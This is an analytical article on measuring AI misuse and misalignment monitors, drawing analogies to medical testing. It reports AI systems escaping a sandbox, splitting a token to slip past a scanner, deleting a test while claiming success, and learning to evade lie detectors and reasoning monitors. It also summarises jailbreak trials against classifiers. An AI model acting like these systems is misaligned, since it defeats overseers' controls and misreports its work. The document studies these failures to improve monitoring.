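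Many test sets are much smaller than this. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught 76% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but they calculated that its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the share of the detector's alerts that were true could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

The items must also be independent and representative of the harmless traffic the monitor will run on. Six thousand messages from 60 long conversations provide much less information than 6,000 messages from separate users.

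Fewer harmful items are needed, because errors in sensitivity affect predictive value less. In the example at the start, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% reduces the share of true alerts from 1.8% to 1.6%. With 100 independent harmful conversations, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. But as in the ideal trial, natural examples are hard to find. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 would take about a million conversations.

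### Estimating how common misuse is

None of these calculations gives the prevalence of misuse, and a developer can't infer it from the monitor's alert rate when nearly all the alerts are false. To estimate it, someone has to check a sample of conversations, including some that the monitor didn't flag. A simple random sample of 10,000 might contain, on average, one harmful conversation.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more efficient method that the image-sharing site Pinterest has used daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to sample items that have high scores or many views. A language model then labels the sample. Each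 sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which cancels out the preference for risky items:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

For each sampled item $i$, $C_i$ is its number of views, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing it, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not. A developer who wanted the share of harmful conversations could set every $C_i$ to 1. The safety model's score affects which items the system checks but is never used as a label. Even an item with a very low score has some chance of being selected.

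Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations with this method as it did by sampling the same number of items by views alone. But favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, an extreme preference for high scores made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did, because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated the result.

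When misuse is rare, a single harmful conversation in a thinly sampled group can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a developer has a million conversations, of which 10,000 have high risk scores. Reviewers check 1,000 of the high-score conversations, each representing 10, and 990 of the other 990,000, each representing 1,000. They find eight harmful conversations in the first group and none in the second, so the estimate is 80 per million. One harmful conversation in the second sample would have raised it to 1,080. By the rule of three, finding none in that sample is compatible with up to about 3,000 harmful conversations in the whole second group.

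Labelling errors cause as much trouble as small samples. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items will produce about as many false detections as true ones. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the same labeller would make misuse look about 11 times as common as it is. The Rogan–Gladen correction can remove this bias if the labeller's error rates are known. But to show that a labeller wrongly flags no more than one harmless conversation in 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 harmless conversations and find no mistakes.

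Pinterest can partly avoid this problem because it mostly wants to know whether violations are rising or falling, and a constant error matters less for a trend, but a developer calculating predictive value needs the actual rate of misuse. Some misuse will also go uncounted however large the sample is, because neither the labeller nor a human expert will recognise it from the text. For the rarest kinds of harm, a range such as "between one in 10,000 and one in a million" may be the best estimate anyone can justify.

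### When a low predictive value is acceptable

The calculations above hold sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed, but both can change with prevalence, especially if people are part of the monitoring system. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors gave a sabotage probability of at least 50% to 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, not a prediction, because auditors who knew that sabotage was so rare would probably raise fewer flags.

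The average prevalence of misuse can also hide large differences between groups of users. If harmful conversations are concentrated among new accounts, an alert on a new account is more likely to be correct than the average alert. Several alerts on the same account are stronger evidence of misuse than one, unless the user is a security researcher whose ordinary work triggers the monitor every day.

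The main objection to concern about predictive value is that a false alarm may take very little effort to check. If an alert only prompts a quick second look, even one true alert in 57 could make the checking worthwhile. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a software company that screened updates to 584 outside packages for malicious code. The researchers accepted a 10% false positive rate to catch more attacks. Over 37 days, the detector raised 46 false alerts and no true ones, since there were no attacks. An engineer needed only a few minutes a day to check the alerts, which the researchers considered very reasonable.

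That worked partly because the company had so little to screen. The monitor in the earlier example raises about 5,090 alerts per million conversations. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a person 424 hours, or nearly five hours for each harmful conversation found. That time might be worth spending to prevent a biological attack but not to catch a petty fraud, and the predictive value doesn't account for how serious the harm is. Reviewers would also have to read about 5,000 harmless conversations, which would intrude on users' privacy.

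A language model could do the second review more cheaply, if it doesn't repeat too many of the first monitor's mistakes. *Escalate or Close* gives a rule for comparing the costs of the two stages. If a system reviews 0.1% of its harmless traffic again, the second stage costs more than the first only when each second review costs more than 1,000 first-stage checks.

The objection also assumes that the second look can resolve a case, which it may not if the harm depends on a customer's permission or purpose. The National Research Council recounts a similar problem with the polygraph, in which the US Central Intelligence Agency once had several hundred unresolved cases and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

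## Red-team trials against monitors

The calculations of predictive value treated sensitivity as fixed, but people trying to get past a monitor can lower its sensitivity by changing how they ask. Ordinary validation of diagnostic tests has no stage to check for this because most diseases do not change in response to being tested.

A sensitivity measured on a fixed set of attacks applies only to those attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who fails with that technique can try another. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. Real attempts aren't independent, because they may all fail for the same reason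 or each may build on what the attacker learned from the last. The 99% figure is therefore little help in predicting how long the monitor would hold out, and the only way to find out is to have capable people attack it.

### Malaria parasites that rapid tests miss

Medicine's nearest equivalent is a malaria test that misses some parasites. The most common rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths, detect a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2, so the test can come back negative even when the patient is very ill. Where clinics treat only people who test positive, these parasites survive and spread while drugs kill the others.

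*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 12,572 people with malaria symptoms near the country's borders. Each person had two rapid tests for the parasite protein HRP2 from the same fingerprick, and one of the tests also detected a second parasite protein. Patients with the second protein but no HRP2 probably had parasites missing the HRP2 gene, and laboratory analysis confirmed many of these cases. The researchers estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases overall, 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella. The DNA beside the missing gene was nearly identical across these parasites, which suggests that a single deletion had spread quickly. Feleke and colleagues attribute its spread to the policy of treating people according to the test result.

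The tests favoured the altered parasites but probably didn't create them. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that the parasites were circulating before HRP2 tests were in wide use. In Peru they emerged in places that had never relied on these tests, as Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) note in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*. A jailbreaker is a more difficult opponent because a person can see a refusal, guess the reason, adjust the next attempt and tell others what worked.

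The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that countries switch to a test for a different protein when HRP2 tests miss more than 5% of cases because of pfhrp2 gene deletions. WHO (2026) reports that HRP2 tests missed up to 80% of cases in countries in the Horn of Africa. In April 2026, WHO approved three alternatives that detect a protein the parasite cannot easily lose. According to WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*, more than 40 countries have reported deletions, but only a few, in South America and the Horn of Africa, have reached levels that require a change. Switching at the first sign of a deletion could do harm, since the older alternatives were less sensitive to parasites without the deletion.

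A developer could adopt a similar rule by deciding in advance what share of missed attacks would lead it to retrain or replace a monitor. Missed attacks are hard to count, because developers have no way to find harmful conversations that is as reliable as the laboratory methods malaria researchers use to find parasites a rapid test missed. Developers could copy the Ethiopian survey by running two monitors that use different evidence, such as text and activations, and having people read the conversations where the monitors disagree. This would still not count attacks that both monitors missed.

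WHO also distinguishes performance on a fixed panel from performance in use. Before buying a test that WHO has not yet approved, a country with many deletions should check that the test detected at least 75% of a standard set of weak samples. WHO's *Rapid diagnostic tests* warns that this score differs from sensitivity, which depends on the mix of infections in a real population.

Evading detection can weaken the evader. Watson and colleagues estimate that parasites without the gene contribute 96.4% as much to new infections each day as ordinary ones do, a small handicap compared with the advantage of escaping treatment. Jailbreaks can do much more harm to a model's abilities. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that had beaten an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer difficult science questions. Its score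 fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that do less damage.

### The 2025 trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against attackers several times. The first large trial was a two-month bounty programme that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the system (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

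The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would make the model answer all of them. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the relevant detail of answers from a model without safeguards. A language model graded each answer against a checklist for that question. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total.

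None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. The choice of questions mattered a lot, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. The grading was also weak, because some of the best reports scored well with very long answers that happened to match many checklist items. Their scores probably overstate how much useful help the attackers obtained.

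One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had exploited a software error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alert. An accuracy study of the classifier would have counted each of those alerts as a success. A red-team trial tests the whole system, including whether the alert stops the answer.

The trial's main weakness was the prototype's false positive rate. The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so participants were attacking a system too restrictive to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

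In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to attack a system protected by its newer classifiers. According to Anthropic's post on the classifiers, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. They had to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

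The system had blocked 95% of prompts in the automated test, but nobody could have predicted from that figure that it would resist attackers for five days and then be defeated. The contest also favoured the attackers in two ways, although a criminal would have more than a week. They quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered alerts.

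Replaying old attacks does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from the bounty programme against a later system, and fewer succeeded than against the original. They cautioned that the result might not be fully representative, because nobody had designed those prompts to beat the later system. The replay of recorded attacks against the Iris probe has the same limitation.

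### The improved classifiers

The January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares four systems that paid red-teamers had attacked. They probably came from the invitation-only programme that Anthropic announced in a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The red-teamers tried to get the systems to answer eight questions, for a top reward of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The paper counts an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

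The table's last two columns give discoveries per million queries and a rough 95% interval, calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
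| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version, with an activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals assume that discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ discoveries is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. The upper limit for a system with two discoveries is the value of $\mu$ at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

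$$e^{-\mu}\left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right) = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \approx 7.2$$

Dividing 7.2 by 226,000 queries gives 32 per million. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning in reverse.

The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely, but intervals can overlap even when the rates differ, so a direct comparison is useful. Together the two systems had 15 vulnerabilities, and the second received about a quarter of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, the second would have two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the first system and the production version gives about 15%.

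Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* nevertheless states that reading the prompt and answer together "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". An improvement is plausible because the new design closed two known gaps, but these counts are too small to confirm it.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because queries aren't independent trials. A participant who finds a promising approach may send hundreds of variations on it, which will tend to succeed or fail together. One vulnerability requires answers to at least six questions, and one skilled person may find several vulnerabilities. The number of independent attempts is probably closer to the number of participants or distinct ideas, and the paper gives neither.

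The number of queries also depends on how the trial was run. For the last two systems, participants no longer had to spend credits to use the model. People who can query freely may send more queries for each discovery, which lowers the discovery rate without making the system stronger. Participants also received sample questions with their grading checklists, which could have raised the rate. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight target questions, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

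Time is a more natural measure of an attacker's effort, though it has problems too. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. According to the paper, this is the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries is likely to take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

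Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 580 hours. That is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, and a well-funded group could easily put in that much work.

All of these rates also depend on who the attackers were. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the system with two text classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A trial with ordinary participants can show that a monitor is weak, but if they fail, more skilled attackers might still succeed. Trials of drugs and diagnostic tests have a similar problem when they exclude the sickest patients, but skilled attackers who were left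 out of a trial can also choose to attack the monitor later.

### Training a model against a detector

A developer can put a monitor under the same kind of pressure by using its alerts to train a model. Training may then reward an undetected lie as much as the truth, or more. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether a model trained this way becomes honest or learns to evade the detector.

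Cundy and Gleave's dataset had about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the facts, which avoids most of the difficulty of determining what a model believes. They trained a lie detector, a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the examples. They then simulated labellers who preferred lies unless the detector caught them, scoring an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

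Suppose the detector catches a share $s$ of lies, and the model can't tell which ones. The average lie is then worth

$$2(1-s) - s = 2 - 3s$$

This is less than the 1 point for a truthful answer whenever $s$ is above one third, so even a mediocre detector should discourage lying. But in the experiment, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies when the detector caught 57% of lies in the dataset. The model had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, though an average lie from the dataset would have been worth only about 0.3 points. When the detector caught 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies.

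The detector's sensitivity therefore had a large effect, but measuring it before training did not show how many lies the detector would catch afterwards. Training had made the easily detected lies rare and the others common, much as malaria treatment did with the two kinds of parasite.

The outcome also depended on the training method. The results above come from a method in which the model writes many answers of its own and learns which ones score well. When Cundy and Gleave used a method that learns only from ready-made pairs of answers, the model had less opportunity to discover what the detector missed, and it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities. The penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour also affected how often it lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero, while a weak one produced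 about 90% undetected lies.

These numbers shouldn't be taken as general thresholds, because they come from one dataset and fairly small models, and a more capable model might find a detector's gaps from fewer examples. The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. The experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to hide signs of lying in its own activations.

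Many of the lies that passed the monitor still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. They also describe work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model changed its reasoning so that it no longer triggered the monitor. A developer that trains against all its monitors may have no reliable way to tell whether the training worked.

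### Looking for attacks in batches of traffic

Refining an attack takes many attempts, which may be easier to detect together than separately. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* examines attempts in batches for this purpose. It cites work by Davies and colleagues (2026) in which jailbreaks refined over repeated attempts, without access to the model's internals, got past even the strongest monitors that judge one exchange at a time.

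The proposed method compares a batch of incoming prompts with a reference collection known to contain no attacks. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Here the data are the model's internal activations on each prompt, and a difference too large to attribute to chance raises an alert about the whole batch. The method needs no examples of attacks, so it might detect new kinds. On a collection of jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which activation features differ, which gives a reviewer a place to start.

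The main difficulty is dilution. Suppose some feature averages 0 on normal prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 2 on attacks. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch consists of attacks, the batch average rises by $2\varepsilon$, while the average of $n$ prompts varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. Detecting the rise 90% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate, requires

$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{n} \approx 3.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3.2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

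A batch with 10% attacks would need about 320 prompts, and one with 1% would need about 32,000. One with 0.1% would need 3.2 million, and the attacker may have finished before the batch reaches that size.

Grouping prompts by account reduces the dilution, so even a simple count of alerts can be informative. Cunningham and colleagues counted red-teaming queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. In shadow deployment, the production version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At rates of 5% and 0.05%, 200 queries would produce about ten alerts from a red-teamer and 0.1 from an ordinary user. If alerts were independent, 99.7% of such red-teamers and about one in 6,500 ordinary users would trigger three or more.

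Some people trigger a monitor repeatedly through legitimate work, so a three-alert rule would flag more harmless accounts than this calculation suggests. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, or develop an attack on another company's model and transfer it once it works. Counting alerts by account makes attacks harder by forcing attackers to take these precautions, but a red-team trial can measure how much harder only if it lets participants use them.

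## Observation of monitors in use

Red-teamers attack a monitor, usually for a few weeks and with targets the developer has chosen. Once the monitor runs on live traffic, the developer can also learn from the model's other users. Google put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini after the tests that Kramár and colleagues describe, and OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a post on activation classifiers that help interrupt policy violations in real time.

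A test set can contain only the failures that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and monitoring as a way to learn how models behave in training and deployment. Monitoring real sessions also shows how often a problem occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. Severe cases of an agent evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of an agent overstating its success. One agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

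Some of those sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection that Alfano and colleagues used to measure the Iris probe's false alarms. A session in which the user wasn't attempting a cyberattack can still contain misconduct by the agent, so a developer needs a separate count for each target condition.

Measuring on live traffic also corrects false positive rates estimated from public data. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer 0.038%. WildChat may not represent current use, according to OpenAI, because people shared those conversations voluntarily and may have held back sensitive ones, and because people use AI differently now than they did a few years ago. To test this, OpenAI had five recent models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations,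 graded the replies for 19 kinds of problem, and compared the results against recent production traffic.

### Verification bias

Live traffic is unlabeled, and reviewers tend to read little besides the alerts. Doctors do something similar when they order a biopsy after a positive scan but not after a negative one. If researchers calculate the scan's accuracy only from patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the cancers the scan missed. This is called verification bias, and it usually makes sensitivity look too high.

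Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and a monitor catches 60 of them. Reviewers read every alert and confirm the 60. User reports later reveal 5 of the 40 that the monitor missed. The developer now knows of 65 harmful exchanges, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 92% (60 of 65) when it is actually 60% (60 of 100).

If $s$ is the true sensitivity and $r$ is the share of misses that come to light, then

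$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,r}$$

If no misses are found, $r$ is zero and the monitor appears perfect, however bad it is. The monitor in the example appears to catch 75% if half of its misses are found. A developer that searches harder for misses therefore makes its own monitor look worse, which discourages searching.

In medical studies, the bias also tends to make specificity look too low, because few healthy people with negative results enter the calculation. This matters much less for monitors of rare misuse, because a developer can count every unflagged exchange as harmless when calculating specificity. In the example, the developer would be wrong about only 40 of nearly a million. The bias does not affect the positive predictive value, as long as reviewers check all the alerts and judge them correctly.

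User reports can give a better estimate if the developer checks what share of the reported exchanges the monitor had flagged. Suppose users were just as likely to report the exchanges that the monitor caught as the ones it missed. They would report about 8 of those 60 catches and 5 of the 40 misses. The monitor would have flagged 8 of the 13 reported exchanges, or 62%, which is close to the true rate of 60%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations when they mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

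The method needs reports that don't depend on the monitor. If the monitor blocks an exchange, no harm follows and there is nothing to report, so the method suits shadow deployment best. People also notice blatant harm more readily than subtle harm, and monitors probably catch more of the blatant harm too, which would make the estimate too high. People who ask for harmful help seldom report themselves, so evidence of misuse has to come from victims, investigators or other companies.

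A monitor that OpenAI built on GPT-5.4 for its internal coding agents has passed a test of this kind. According to AINews, it flagged every incident that employees had reported, along with others that would have gone unnoticed. Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports is the right test, but the strength of the result depends on how many incidents were reported. If there were ten, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing about a quarter of such incidents. Incidents that employees never noticed may also be harder for the monitor to catch.

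### Checking exchanges that the monitor did not flag

The standard medical remedy, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, is to estimate the misses from people with negative results who did have the reference test. For a monitor, reviewers read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If a share $h$ of the sample is harmful, then

$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{\text{confirmed alerts}}{\text{confirmed alerts} + h \times \text{unflagged exchanges}}$$

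When misuse is rare, this takes a very large sample. In the example, 10,000 random checks would find none of the 40 misses about two-thirds of the time. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 10,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses in the million. The monitor's 60 catches could then be all of the harmful exchanges or only a sixth of them. No possible result of the sample gives an estimate near the true sensitivity of 60%. Finding no misses gives an estimate of 100%. Finding exactly one, which would happen about a quarter of the time, implies 100 misses in the million and a sensitivity of 38%, and finding more would lower the estimate further.

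Reviewers can find more misses by favouring exchanges with high scores, as Pinterest does. Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 990,000, they would find about 15 misses in the first group and probably none in the second. Each of the 15 would count as two in the estimate, because reviewers read half of that group.

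| Evidence about misses | Misses found | Estimated total | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports added to confirmed alerts | 5 | 5 | 92% |
| 10,000 random checks, likeliest result | 0 | 0, but up to about 300 | 100%, but as low as 17% |
| 10,000 random checks, next likeliest result | 1 | 100 | 38% |
| 10,000 checks chosen by score, typical result | 15 | 30 | 67% |
| Truth | | 40 | 60% |

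The estimate from sampling by score is much closer, and the developer gets 15 real examples to use in retraining. But half the developer's checks went to 1% of the traffic, so it knows less about the rest. If it finds no misses in 5,000 low-scoring exchanges, there could still be up to about 600 in the low-scoring traffic as a whole, twice the limit from purely random checks. Sampling by score therefore measures near misses well but is poor at ruling out a blind spot, a kind of misuse to which the monitor gives low scores.

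A different monitor can reveal misuse that the first one misses, because its scores depend on different evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Any estimate of sensitivity based on Anthropic's earlier alerts would have left out that misuse. The self-assessments also flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, though both may have missed some of the same ones. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose conversations to evaluate.

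Random checks also mean reading private conversations that nobody has reason to suspect. A developer could have a language model read the sample and show people only what it flags. This would protect privacy but bring back verification bias, because nobody would check the conversations that the model didn't flag.

### Anthropic's shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the production version of its improved Constitutional Classifiers in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that the activation probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and that the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 that would have been refused.

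Very different monitors could produce those 500 alerts:

| Harmful exchanges in the million | True alerts | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 490 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 45% | 90% |

If people read the 500 alerts, they could tell the last row from the other two, but not the first row from the second, even though one of those two monitors is nine times as sensitive as the other. To tell those two apart, they would have to look for misses.

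The two-stage design has built-in verification bias. The text classifier examines only what the probe escalates, so it can reveal the probe's false alarms but not its misses. A developer could reduce this bias by also sending the second stage a random 1% of the traffic that the probe does not escalate. At the rates in this trial, that would increase the second stage's workload by only about a sixth. The sampling would still not find exchanges that both stages misjudge.

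Refusal rates are hard to interpret even when comparing systems. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first practical version. But in their own comparison of four systems, the final system refused somewhat more production traffic than its two immediate predecessors. The single classifier that reads prompt and answer together refused 0.038%, and the pair of text classifiers refused 0.036%. The final system may have caught more harm or raised more false alarms, or users may have been asking for different things.

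A monitor in shadow deployment doesn't interrupt the exchange, so a reviewer can read the model's whole answer and judge whether it gave harmful help. Reviewers can't do this when a monitor in full operation refuses a request. But users see no refusals during a shadow deployment, so it doesn't show how attackers will behave once they can react to refusals after the launch.

### OpenAI's long-running model

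Observation also reveals failures that developers' tests didn't include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. When staff used it on a limited scale under monitoring, it did things that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access. It found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

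In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that scored its work. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program reassemble them later, so the scanner never received the whole token. Both its reasoning and its messages to the user stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that judges one action at a time could easily approve every step of such a plan.

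OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they still missed to be low in severity.

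The replay is reasonable evidence that the new monitor handles the problems that prompted it, but weak evidence of its general sensitivity. Every case came from a failure that somebody had already noticed and that OpenAI had used to design the safeguards. The account gives no counts. The model also chose its actions anew in each replay, and OpenAI acknowledges that it might not attempt the same misconduct again, partly because staff couldn't reproduce the environments perfectly. Running the original transcripts through the monitor would have provided a fixed number of cases, but wouldn't have tested what happened after the monitor paused a session.

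The severity ratings are also open to question. In one miss, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. These incidents may be minor if rated by their results, but they look more serious if rated by what the model attempted. A developer should decide whether to rate severity by results or by attempts before it runs the replay.

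OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account. For example, six weeks without an incident would be compatible with a true rate of one every two weeks, even if staff noticed every one.

OpenAI has since described a wider set of checks in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Audits can reveal unreported misses, provided the auditors also read sessions that raised no alert.

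None of these checks applies to unmonitored sessions. According to AINews, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent activity was outside the GPT-5.4 monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. But OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor every training run or other model use that involved tools, because it concentrated on those it considered riskiest. A coverage figure therefore depends on which activity the developer counts. The volume of unmonitored activity also may not reflect its risk, since an agent in an unusual set-up may have fewer restrictions. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's new arrangement, activation classifiers inspect every token a model produces and pass anomalies to automated investigators.

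### How detection decays

A monitor can get worse even if its software doesn't change, because people find new ways to ask for harmful help. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

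This would have been hard to detect from the number of alerts. If the number of jailbreaks had stayed the same, missed jailbreaks would have risen 27-fold, but correct alerts would have fallen by only about 5%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Weekly retraining prevented most of the decay, and it needed no human labels after the first month. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as retraining with human labels for every earlier prompt. The method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most new versions by their resemblance to old ones.

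Any jailbreak the detector misses goes into the training data as a harmless prompt, so this procedure may teach the detector to ignore a completely new kind of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method that doesn't use the detector's labels. It separates the jailbreak wording in a prompt from the harmful question, attaches the wording to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the second method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the second method found some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed. It would suit a developer looking for blind spots, but it raises too many false alarms to block users automatically.

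The study shows that decay happens, but the rate it measured may not apply to current monitors. Piet and colleagues assembled the timeline from public collections and took many of the jailbreaks from a website where users voted for their favourites. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it. People trying to beat a particular monitor could make it decay much faster, as the four successful attackers did in the last two days of Anthropic's public contest.

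### Medicine's record

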